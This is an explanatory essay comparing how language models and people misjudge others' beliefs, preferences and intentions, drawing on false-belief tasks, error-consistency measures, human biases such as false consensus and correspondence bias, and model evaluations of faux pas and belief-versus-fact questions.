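# How machine mistakes in modeling people differ from human social misjudgment

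## The abilities compared and three kinds of mistake

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behavior. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), psychologists who asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming that others have them makes it possible to make predictions.

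Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make predictions about people too. A chatbot that answers a vague question has to settle on what the user probably meant, and some researchers ask language models how people will choose or how they will fill in a survey. Whatever a person or a machine uses to make these predictions, explicitly or not, is a *model of people*. People's models of each other go wrong daily, and so do those of language models. Whether the two go wrong in the same places is a harder question than which goes wrong more often, and asking it precisely requires some vocabulary.

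### Belief, preference and intent

People routinely attribute beliefs to one another. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) illustrates this with a woman who stops and searches through her purse. An onlooker thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in the purse. Her belief explains the search even if the phone is on the kitchen table.

*Preference inference* means working out what someone wants from what they choose or say. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie. Her choice is the same in both cases, so an observer who ignores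 the boxes she turned down can misread her preferences.

*Intent recognition* means working out what a speaker is trying to achieve with a request or remark. For example, a customer asks a store clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk asks how many the customer wants. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, an early attempt to get a computer to recognize intent, Perrault and Allen point out that the clerk has inferred both that the customer wants steaks and that fetching them would help. The customer may have meant to pick them up alone. The same words can also express different intents. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, but a parent dropping a child at the station may only be checking that the child knows.

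These abilities depend on one another, because what people do depends on both what they want and what they believe. For example, someone might walk toward a noodle shop that has closed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) discuss a case like this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The walk is evidence that the person likes noodles if they think the shop is open, but it is no evidence either way if they know it has closed. So an observer who gets the belief wrong will probably get the preference wrong too.

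### One false-belief story

In a *false-belief task*, the test-taker must predict what someone will do based on a belief that the test-taker knows is false. In the standard version, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket. To reach this answer by reasoning about Sally, the test-taker has to recognize that she saw the chocolate go into the basket, did not see Anne move it, therefore still believes it is there, and wants it. Someone who considers only where the chocolate is will answer "the box."

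Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the chocolate where it was, a test-taker could predict Sally's behavior from the chocolate's location, without considering what Sally believes. Once Anne moves it, the chocolate's location and Sally's belief lead to different predictions.

A right answer therefore shows that the test-taker did not simply report where the chocolate is. What else it shows is disputed. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) separate two claims that people often conflate: that a language model gives the same answers as people, and that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They imagine a false-belief story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. The correct answer is that Anne will look in the kitchen, but someone who knew only where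 forks are usually kept would guess the same. A test-taker could also have seen the story before and remembered the answer.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because passing takes more than understanding belief. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) note that the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. One way to separate these demands from understanding belief is to run a matched task that doesn't involve belief. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child says what the photograph shows. The child still has to set aside how things are now. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the Sally task probably has trouble with beliefs in particular, while a child who fails both may have trouble with something more general.

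Bloom and German conclude that a child's or an animal's success on the task is informative, but failure often is not. That difference looks smaller for a language model, because its training data may include the Sally story many times.

### How a language model learns about people

Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the usual training in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Developers first split a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. People wrote most of that text, and a lot of it is about people, including novels, arguments, advice columns, and court reports. A model will be better at continuing a story about Sally's return if it keeps track internally of what she saw, or if it has stored the story. In a later stage, human raters label the model's outputs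 by how well they match the behavior the developers want, and further training makes the preferred responses more common. These ratings are evidence of what people approve of in an answer, which may differ from what people believe or would do.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On the Sally story, it might first write that Sally left before the chocolate moved, then use that to answer "the basket". The extra steps help the model combine facts already in the story, but they don't by themselves give it new observations of how people behave.

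### Telling the mistakes apart

A *humanlike error* is a mistake that people also make, on the same items and in the same direction. Identifying one requires checking both the items and the direction.

The direction of a mistake is which wrong answer someone gives. If the story had a third hiding place, such as Sally's coat pocket, a person who slipped would probably say "the box", because they know the chocolate is there. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the tendency for what we know to distort our judgment of what others believe. A language model that said "the box" would err in the same direction as people, while one that said "the pocket" would be making some other mistake.

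Two test-takers can get the same score by missing entirely different questions, so it matters which ones each of them misses. Suppose a test has ten questions. Questions 1 to 3 are stories in which the reader knows a secret that the character does not. Questions 4 to 6 are familiar stories with one detail changed, and the rest are plain.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
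|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Language model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |

A report that gave only the scores would make these two look alike, though they do not share a single miss.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, offer a way to put a number on this. They developed it to compare people with image-recognition programs, but it works for any set of questions with right and wrong answers. Start with the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. In the table that is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Then work out how much agreement to expect if each had scored 70% with no connection between their misses. Both would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58. The measure, called error consistency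 and written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here it is (0.40 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about −0.43. A value of 1 would mean that the two missed exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean that their misses overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A negative value means that their misses overlapped less than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when scores are high. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision programs, notes that two test-takers who each get 95% right will agree on about 90% of the questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. It therefore treats raw agreement as mostly a restatement of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes two limits of κ. It is undefined when both test-takers are perfect, since there are no errors to compare, and it can cover its whole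 range from −1 to 1 only when their accuracies are equal.

Ten questions are also far too few. If the language model's three misses had fallen at random, they would have avoided the person's three about 29% of the time, so the pattern in the table could easily be due to chance. κ also ignores which wrong answer was given, so two wrong answers count as agreement even if one is "the box" and the other "the pocket". Even a high κ with matching wrong answers would not show how the answers were produced, because different procedures can produce the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary for concluding that two systems use the same strategy, but not sufficient.

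A *brittle error* is a mistake that appears when a problem is changed in a way that leaves it easy for people. If Sally stands in the doorway and watches Anne move the chocolate from the basket to the box, most people would easily say that Sally will look in the box. A language model that relies on the usual wording may still answer "the basket". The measure is the model's drop in accuracy from the original version to the changed one, compared with people's drop. If a language model drops from 90% to 60% while people drop from 95% to 93%, the model has lost 30 points and people only 2, so the change made little difference to people. Researchers have to test people on the changed version to know this. Hu and colleagues warn that an altered story can add new demands, such as more characters to follow or some physical reasoning, and that people may also struggle with these.

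An *alien error* is a systematic mistake that people rarely make. An example would be a language model always naming whichever container the story mentioned last. To establish such an error, researchers need to show that it recurs across many stories and wordings, and that people answering the same questions rarely make it. Alien errors can overlap with brittleness, since people seldom make the mistakes that a harmless change to a problem causes in a machine, but an alien error may also occur on unaltered problems.

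### Correct answers and correct predictions

A fourth possibility is a *missing human bias*, where the language model reasons correctly about a problem but fails to predict the mistakes people make on it.

Evans and colleagues describe hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount a reward steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. In a simple version that exaggerates the effect, a reward *d* days away feels worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its face value. Today, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the preference flips: $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44. So the person plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 takes the $100. A language model that reasons flawlessly may observe that waiting one more day earns $10 in both cases and wrongly predict that the person will stick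 to the plan.

Answering a question and predicting how people will answer it are different tasks, so the first should be scored against the correct answers and the second against people's actual replies. Suppose a language model that would get all ten questions in the table right is asked to predict the person's answers instead. If it predicts a correct answer every time, it scores 100% against the correct answers but 70% against the person's replies. It fails only on questions 1 to 3, which the person got wrong and where a warning would have been useful.

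The kind of error determines what someone relying on the prediction can do about it. Suppose a company drafts a refund notice and uses a language model to predict whether customers will understand it. If the model makes humanlike errors, it may rate the notice as clear for the same reason the writer does, because both already have the intended meaning, and its prediction then adds little. An alien error is easier for a colleague to catch, if one checks. Brittle errors make the model's track record less reliable, because good predictions about last year's notices may not carry over to a slightly different one. A model that lacks a human bias may interpret the notice perfectly and wrongly predict that customers will too.

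With preferences, a prediction can be right while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Many methods for inferring what people want assume that they choose nearly optimally apart from random slips, usually using the noisy-rational choice model. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what they want. Random slips tend to cancel out over many observations, but a bias skews choices in the same direction every time, so more data can make an observer surer of the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could correctly predict the next cigarette and still wrongly conclude that this person wants to go on smoking.

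## How people misjudge one another

Nearly all adults know where Sally will look, but people don't always use their knowledge that others have their own beliefs. Birch and Bloom reported traces of the child's mistake in adults given a subtler version of the story.

### Taking one's own view for someone else's

*Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) describes a game in which a "director" tells a participant which objects to move around a grid. Before the instructions begin, the participant hides an object, such as a roll of tape, in a bag, so that only the participant knows what it is. A cassette tape sits where both can see it. When the director asks for "the tape", he can only mean the cassette. But the word fits the roll better, and participants often took it to mean the roll. Some tried to move the bag. In a second experiment, participants made the same mistake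 when they believed that the director was wrong about what the bag contained.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016) give the original error rates in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*. Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the critical trials, and 71% of participants did so at least once in four such trials. In control trials, the instruction didn't fit the hidden object, which was something like a battery, and nobody tried to move it.

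Hawkins and Goodman think these errors come partly from good social reasoning. The original director was working with the experimenters and gave scripted instructions. A real director who knew that some objects were out of sight would probably say "cassette tape". A listener who expects that precision but hears only "the tape" has some reason to pick whatever fits the word best. They tested this by running the game online twice. With 17 pairs of players and the original wording, players chose the hidden object in 43% of critical trials. With 32 pairs and directors who could choose their own words, the rate was 24%, or 10% without the two hardest sets of objects, one of which had a round hairbrush in view and a flat one hidden.

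So the script probably explains a good part of the original result, but not all, since players in the second version still never went for the hidden object in control trials. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* adds that adults made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule, which suggests that the effort of ignoring some of the objects doesn't fully explain the errors. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the game is a reliable test of theory of mind, because a player can do well by ignoring every slot the director can't see, without thinking further about the director's beliefs.

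People make a similar mistake about tone of voice. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) played 70 students answering machine messages from a man named Tom. In one, Tom tells his friend Steve that a certain comedian is so hilarious that Steve has to see him to believe it. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but Steve didn't know Tom's opinion. The students judged whether the message was sarcastic, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes).

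| | Event went badly | Event went well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tom meant | 0.61 | −0.52 | 1.13 |
| How the listener would take it | 0.34 | −0.27 | 0.61 |

The listener hears the same recording in both cases, so the gap in the second row should be zero. The students allowed for the listener's ignorance, but this removed only a little less than half of the gap.

In another of the five experiments, Epley and colleagues played 53 students part of a Queen song backward. They told about half of them beforehand to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana", and 88% of those students heard the words. None of the others did. Yet the students who had been primed guessed that around half of their classmates would hear the phrase without any hint. This is the curse of knowledge in an unusually pure form, because the students had learned minutes earlier what to listen for. (They also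 heard the clip three times, and the others only once, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

People's own choices similarly affect their judgment of others. In 1931 Katz and Allport found that students who admitted to more cheating also thought that more of their fellow students cheated. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named the pattern and tested it in four studies at Stanford. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. One story asked whether they would sign a release letting a supermarket use their candid remark in a television commercial. Students who would sign estimated that 76% of their peers would sign, while students who would refuse estimated that 57% would sign. The second study asked 80 students about their own traits, habits and expectations. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category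 thought it was more common than other students did, though only about half of these differences were statistically reliable even by a lenient standard.

The last study used a real choice. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would, and those who refused estimated 33%. The name "false consensus" is a little misleading here, because the students who agreed were almost exactly right. Ross and colleagues measured the difference between the two groups' estimates, which shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one or by how much.

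### Reading character and intention into behavior

Students' own choices about wearing the sandwich board were also related to how they judged each other. Ross and colleagues asked them to rate the personality of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear it and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People seem to treat their own choice as the normal response to a situation and a different choice as evidence of the other person's personality.

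People draw conclusions about character even when they know that someone had no choice. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay that either defended or criticized Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some students learned that the writer had chosen a side freely, others that an instructor had assigned it. All the students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

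| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

"The Attribution of Attitudes" (Jones and Harris, 1967) tested how people judge a writer's views from an essay for or against Fidel Castro. When participants were told that the writers had chosen their positions, they rated the pro-Castro writers as much more favorable to Castro than the anti-Castro writers. About half of that gap remained when participants were told that the positions had been assigned, even though an assigned essay is weak evidence of what its writer believes. Psychologists now call this error *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a matching attitude or trait from behavior that the situation already explains.

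Jones and Harris worried that some students had not understood that the speaker's side was assigned, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students and a new cover story about a college debate. Students said that a debater with an assigned side had very little choice, but on average they still rated an assigned pro-Castro speaker at 41 and an assigned anti-Castro speaker at 24. Some students first wrote an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference to the average ratings. A third experiment, with tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation, gave the same general result.

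One could reasonably object to calling all of this an error. A fluent defense of Castro might show that the writer knew the arguments well, and people who know the arguments for a position are perhaps more likely to hold it. To address this, Jones and Harris had the speaker in their third experiment work from a list of ready-made arguments, and listeners still inferred an attitude from the assigned speech. According to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page on the bias, researchers replicated the effect with the same method for over 30 years, mostly with American college students.

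The actor-observer asymmetry, a better-known claim about how people explain behavior, has held up much worse. It says that people explain their own behavior by their situation ("I was late because of traffic") and other people's by their character ("she was late because she's careless"). In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, Malle (2006) pooled 173 published studies and found an average effect close to zero. The asymmetry appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones, which looks more like people flattering themselves than a general difference between actors and observers. This result doesn't undermine the Castro experiments, which concern only how people judge others. But it is a reason not to check a machine against every human bias listed in a textbook, since some of those biases may not be well supported.

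People also tend to see actions as deliberate. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, gave adults sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate or accidental act. Participants who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions intentional than those who had time. When Rosset asked other participants to describe the actions, without mentioning accidents, they gave more intentional readings, even for "She broke the vase". In a third study, participants who had sorted sentences into intentional and unintentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than a comparison group did. Rosset takes this as a sign that calling something an accident requires extra thought. Memory is an indirect measure of this, and the comparison of fast and slow answers seems more persuasive to me.

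### Accuracy with real people

Most of these experiments used invented characters or strangers, so they show which way people err but not how accurately they judge the people around them. Lie detection has been studied extensively. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned toward believing what they heard.

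People often wrongly predict what medical treatment a close relative would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates, usually relatives who might one day have to decide for them, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had already discussed treatment wishes.

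*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) used 25 experiments to test the usual advice to put yourself in the other person's position. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, catch lies and predict what their spouses liked, with or without instructions to take the other person's perspective. The instructions did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything lowered it slightly overall, although most people in a pretest had expected them to help. Participants who were given the instructions relied less on their own views, but the judgments they made instead were no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, an article on Epley's book about reading other minds, calls this "perspective getting" to distinguish it from perspective taking.

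This result seems to conflict with the finding that earlier conversations did not help surrogates. Perhaps a conversation helps mainly when it covers the question the surrogate will later have to answer. A couple can talk about not wanting to be "kept alive by machines" without discussing a month on a ventilator with a fair chance of recovery.

### Why people make these mistakes

Epley and colleagues propose that people judge another person's view by starting with their own and adjusting it. After each adjustment, they check whether the result is a plausible guess about the other person, and if it isn't, they adjust further. Because they start from their own view and stop at the first plausible answer, they usually stop too close to where they began.

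One experiment tested the stopping rule directly, using 78 Harvard students and messages like Tom's but sent by e-mail. Some students estimated what percentage of readers would take a message as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. For messages that followed a bad event, the plausible range was 59% to 73%, and the average estimate was 61%. For messages that followed a good event, the range was 64% to 78%, and the average estimate was 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students themselves knew. If people gave their own view too much weight in an average, their estimates should have been near the middle.

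Moving away from one's own view takes attention, so haste should make the error worse. Epley and colleagues gave 96 students the answering machine messages and told half of them to answer within three seconds. The hurried students answered that the listener would hear sarcasm 66% of the time after a bad event and 28% of the time after a good one. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. The hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would disagree with them (about 1.0 seconds) than that the listener would agree (0.8 seconds). Time pressure also made Rosset's participants more likely to see intention, and Shortcogs, a reference site on cognitive biases, describes a similar effect of alcohol.

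The experiment with the backward song gave less clear support for the theory. Students nodded or shook their heads while they estimated how many classmates would hear the phrase. Nodding was supposed to make them accept an early guess. The predicted pattern appeared, but it barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither of its two component differences was significant on its own, so I would put little weight on this result.

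People who know a lot about others can still misjudge them, because they use themselves as the starting point. Van Boven, one of Epley's co-authors, describes two steps in judging other people's emotions. People first estimate how they would feel in the other person's situation, and then adjust for differences between the two of them. Either step can go wrong. In the first step, for example, someone who has just eaten may underestimate how hungry they would be after a day without food, and so underestimate a stranger's hunger, even if the two are exactly alike.

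Motives also matter, though probably less than cognitive causes. Believing that most people would do as we do is comforting, and this could produce false consensus without any failure of attention. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, an overview of the research, reports more support for cognitive explanations than for motivational ones. The company people keep is another possible cause. Someone who spends most of their time with friends who share their views will see a biased sample of opinion, and could overestimate agreement even while reasoning correctly about that sample.

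A motive to be accurate can reduce the error. Epley and colleagues had 61 students taste Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimate what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. In a pilot test, half of the uninformed tasters had got it right, no better than guessing. The students estimated 65% on average. Those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate said 54%. So at least some of the usual error comes from not bothering to think further.

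### When a bias is a sensible guess

Some of these "biases" are what a careful reasoner would do with little information. Take a student who has no idea how many classmates would wear the sandwich board, and who considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. The student then learns one fact: what they themselves would do. A standard formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the share of people who would say yes as

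(number of yeses seen + 1) / (number of people seen + 2)

If a student's only evidence is their own choice, a student who would wear the sign should estimate that 67% of students would wear it, and one who would refuse should estimate 33%. The students' actual estimates averaged 62% and 33%. On this account, a large gap between the two groups is not evidence of bad reasoning, because the groups have different evidence.

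The defense weakens quickly as people get other evidence. If the student had already watched 20 classmates decide, ten each way, their own choice should move the estimate only to 12/23 (52%) or 11/23 (48%). Real students know something about their classmates, so their estimates should probably have differed by less than they did. Simply Psychology also reports that the effect persists after people receive accurate information about others, and it is hard to justify that as sensible guessing.

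Similar defenses exist for the other errors. Most of what people do is deliberate, so "on purpose" is a good first guess about an unfamiliar action. Most statements are probably true, so people who tend to believe what they hear will do better in ordinary life than in an experiment where half the statements are lies. Hawkins and Goodman's listeners expected the director to be helpful, which directors usually are. These shortcuts work in ordinary situations but fail in unusual ones, which psychologists tend to create. Their experiments are therefore useful for learning how people reason, but a poor guide to how often people are wrong in daily life.

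### What to compare a machine with

Many of the errors people make about others lean toward what they themselves know, would choose, or believe. Exceptions include the tendency to believe liars and to expect others to choose more rationally than they do. Researchers can measure the lean by changing what the judge knows while keeping fixed what the other person knows, as Epley and colleagues did with Tom's messages. If a machine's prediction of Steve's reaction shifts when it is told that Tom hated the show, it is making the human error. An error that stays the same size whichever version the machine reads has some other cause.

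The size of the human error depends heavily on conditions. With the same twelve messages, the background story shifted answers by 38 percentage points when students were hurried and by 5 points when they were not. A machine with a shift of 20 points would look much less biased than the hurried students and much more biased than the unhurried ones. A claim that a machine "matches human performance" should state how much time the people had and whether they had any reason to try hard.

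People's judgments also differ, most of all when the evidence conflicts. In Jones and Harris's first experiment, the estimates for an assigned pro-Castro essay had a standard deviation of about 12 points, against 3 to 4 points in the other three conditions. Some students apparently took the essay nearly at face value, while others discounted it almost entirely. In the second experiment, students who read an assigned pro-Castro speech without first writing one of their own gave estimates that closely followed their own opinion of Castro (a correlation of 0.93), though there were only seven of them. The average estimate in the first experiment, 44, may therefore describe few of the students who produced it. A machine that always answered 44 would match the human average but poorly model how any one of those students judged the writer.

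## Standard psychological tests given to people and models

The most direct way to compare machines with people is to give both the same test. Researchers give stories that psychologists have already published to a group of people and to a language model, then score both by the same rules. Each person usually takes the test once. The model takes it many times because its answers vary, each time in a new chat with no memory of the last. Fifteen runs of one model show how consistent that model is, but they don't substitute for a sample of fifty people, who differ in age, patience and experience.

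In the best-known study of this kind, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 1,907 people and three language models during 2023. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, are now several generations old. In the main set of five tests, each model took each test 15 times, and about 50 people took each one. One test used false-belief stories like Sally's, another used ironic remarks, and a third was about faux pas. In the "hinting" test, the test-taker reads indirect requests and must say what the speaker wants done. In the "strange stories" test, the test-taker explains why a character said something untrue, such as a lie or a bluff.

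| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people |
| Irony | above people | below | below |
| Hinting | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Strange stories | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Faux pas | below people | far below | above |

LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three models on most of the tests but the best on the faux pas test, where it also outscored people. Strachan and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why.

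### The faux pas test

In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her best friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible, and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The test-taker must say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and then whether Lisa knew the curtains were new (the correct answer is no).

In one test story, Lisa insults her best friend Jill's new curtains. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it often answered that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as a mistake. That answer is literally correct, but most readers assume that a best friend wouldn't insult curtains she knew were new, and the test measures whether the test-taker makes the same assumption.

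Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might think of the right answer but find other answers just as plausible. Or it might find the right answer most plausible but not commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right, which supports the third explanation. They suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements made the model this cautious.

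In every faux pas story, the speaker didn't know the fact that made the remark offensive, so a model could get full marks by always attributing ignorance, without using the story. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with three alternative endings each. In one, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry as a boy, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a school reunion. She complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, asks him where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she doesn't know who he is, the second suggests nothing either way, and the third suggests that she does know.

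People and both GPT models changed their answers to fit the ending. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often after the first remark than after the second, but its answers to the second and third did not reliably differ. It also reported that somebody had said something offensive in every story, even when the only remark was neutral. Its high score on the original test therefore probably came from a tendency to answer "didn't know", which happened to match the answer key.

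The same experiment also shows how often each test-taker declined to choose:

| Share of "unsure" answers | Speaker seems not to know | No evidence | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's 47% rate of unsure answers is hard to call a mistake, because a question about the bar reveals nothing about what Amanda knows. People's willingness to choose an answer anyway seems less defensible. GPT-4's 19% rate is more clearly a fault, since the remark about poetry reveals the answer and no person was unsure about it.

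People made different mistakes. Some answered that nobody had said anything wrong, because the speaker had forgotten the relevant fact and so wasn't to blame. In the new stories, people identified the offensive remark 84% of the time, and all three models identified it every time. Under the curse of knowledge, a reader who knows that the curtains are new might assume that Lisa knows too. Only 2 of 349 GPT responses contained that mistake. By the definitions used here, GPT-4's refusal to commit was closer to an alien error than a humanlike one.

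GPT-4's score on the faux pas test may also have depended on the instructions. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) gave an adult version of the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told them to give the single most likely answer. GPT-4 scored 92%. People had scored 95% in an earlier study, and GPT-4 had scored about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' test. The instruction probably helped, but Holl-Etten and colleagues also asked more questions about each story and did not automatically mark hedged answers wrong, so it is unclear how much the instruction helped. Their data are from November 2023.

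GPT-4 still hedged on another test in the study, which asks why a character said something. It used words like "maybe" or "probably" in almost 30% of its answers, compared with about 6% in an earlier sample of people.

### Beliefs that contradict the facts

Another kind of error appears when someone's belief conflicts with what a model has learned about the world. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief, divided into 13 tasks. Their main finding was that models may fail to acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs, according to a Nature Asia press release that shares the study's title, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

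Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about the user's belief, but according to Zou, ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* reports that the newest models in the study were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, so the problem isn't ignorance of the facts.

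In *Belief in the Machine*, the 2024 version of the study, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues report that models were 80.7% accurate on third-person tasks ("James believes...") but only 54.4% accurate on first-person tasks ("I believe..."). This gap suggests that the models could often represent a mistaken belief but had trouble when the user held it.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, looked for the cause in ten newer or smaller models that anyone can download, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. They used one of the original tasks, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The choices are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. Half of the 1,000 statements were false. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones.

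This gap depended on the verb. It grew to 50 points for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it reversed, with accuracy 14 points higher for false statements. The reversal makes sense if the models were checking the statement instead of answering the question. Someone who doubts a false statement is right to doubt it, so a model that checks the facts would also answer "yes".

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. On false statements, they answered correctly 25% of the time when their reasoning was mainly fact-checking and 76% of the time when it was not. Nguyen and Salim then got better evidence about the cause by changing the instructions. For "believe" and three similar phrases, accuracy on false statements was 48% with the normal prompt, 37% when the prompt required fact-checking, and 81% when it forbade fact-checking. Forbidding it took one sentence and removed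 most of the errors, so these models could do the task but often checked facts instead.

Nguyen and Salim tested no people, so any answer about whether people make this error is tentative. A person who hears "I believe X. Do I believe X?" would presumably say yes. In conversation, though, people often respond to a friend's false belief by correcting it, and the friend wouldn't take the correction as a denial that they held the belief. Answering "no" to the question therefore looks like an error people wouldn't make, while correcting the belief instead of answering looks more ordinary.

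The error resembles the one that young children make about Sally, since in both cases the answer follows the facts instead of the person's belief. On questions about the real world, what a model has learned can interfere with its answer much as a person's own knowledge would. This complicates a suggestion by Strachan and colleagues that false-belief stories are hard for people because they must set aside their own view of where things are, while a language model may have no such view. The suggestion may still hold for made-up details, such as where a chocolate is in a story.

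### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests put one belief inside another, as in "Anne thinks that Sally believes the chocolate is in the basket". Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven new stories with true-or-false statements about them. They define "order" as the number of mental states involved, including the reader's own, so "I think you believe" is second order. Their 29,259 human participants each judged one statement. They tested five models between February 2023 and January 2024, and GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM did best.

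| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

In Street and colleagues' statistical test, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from adults at order 6, although they write that it exceeded adult performance there. The gap is 6 answers out of 56, which come from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. People did significantly better than both models at order 5.

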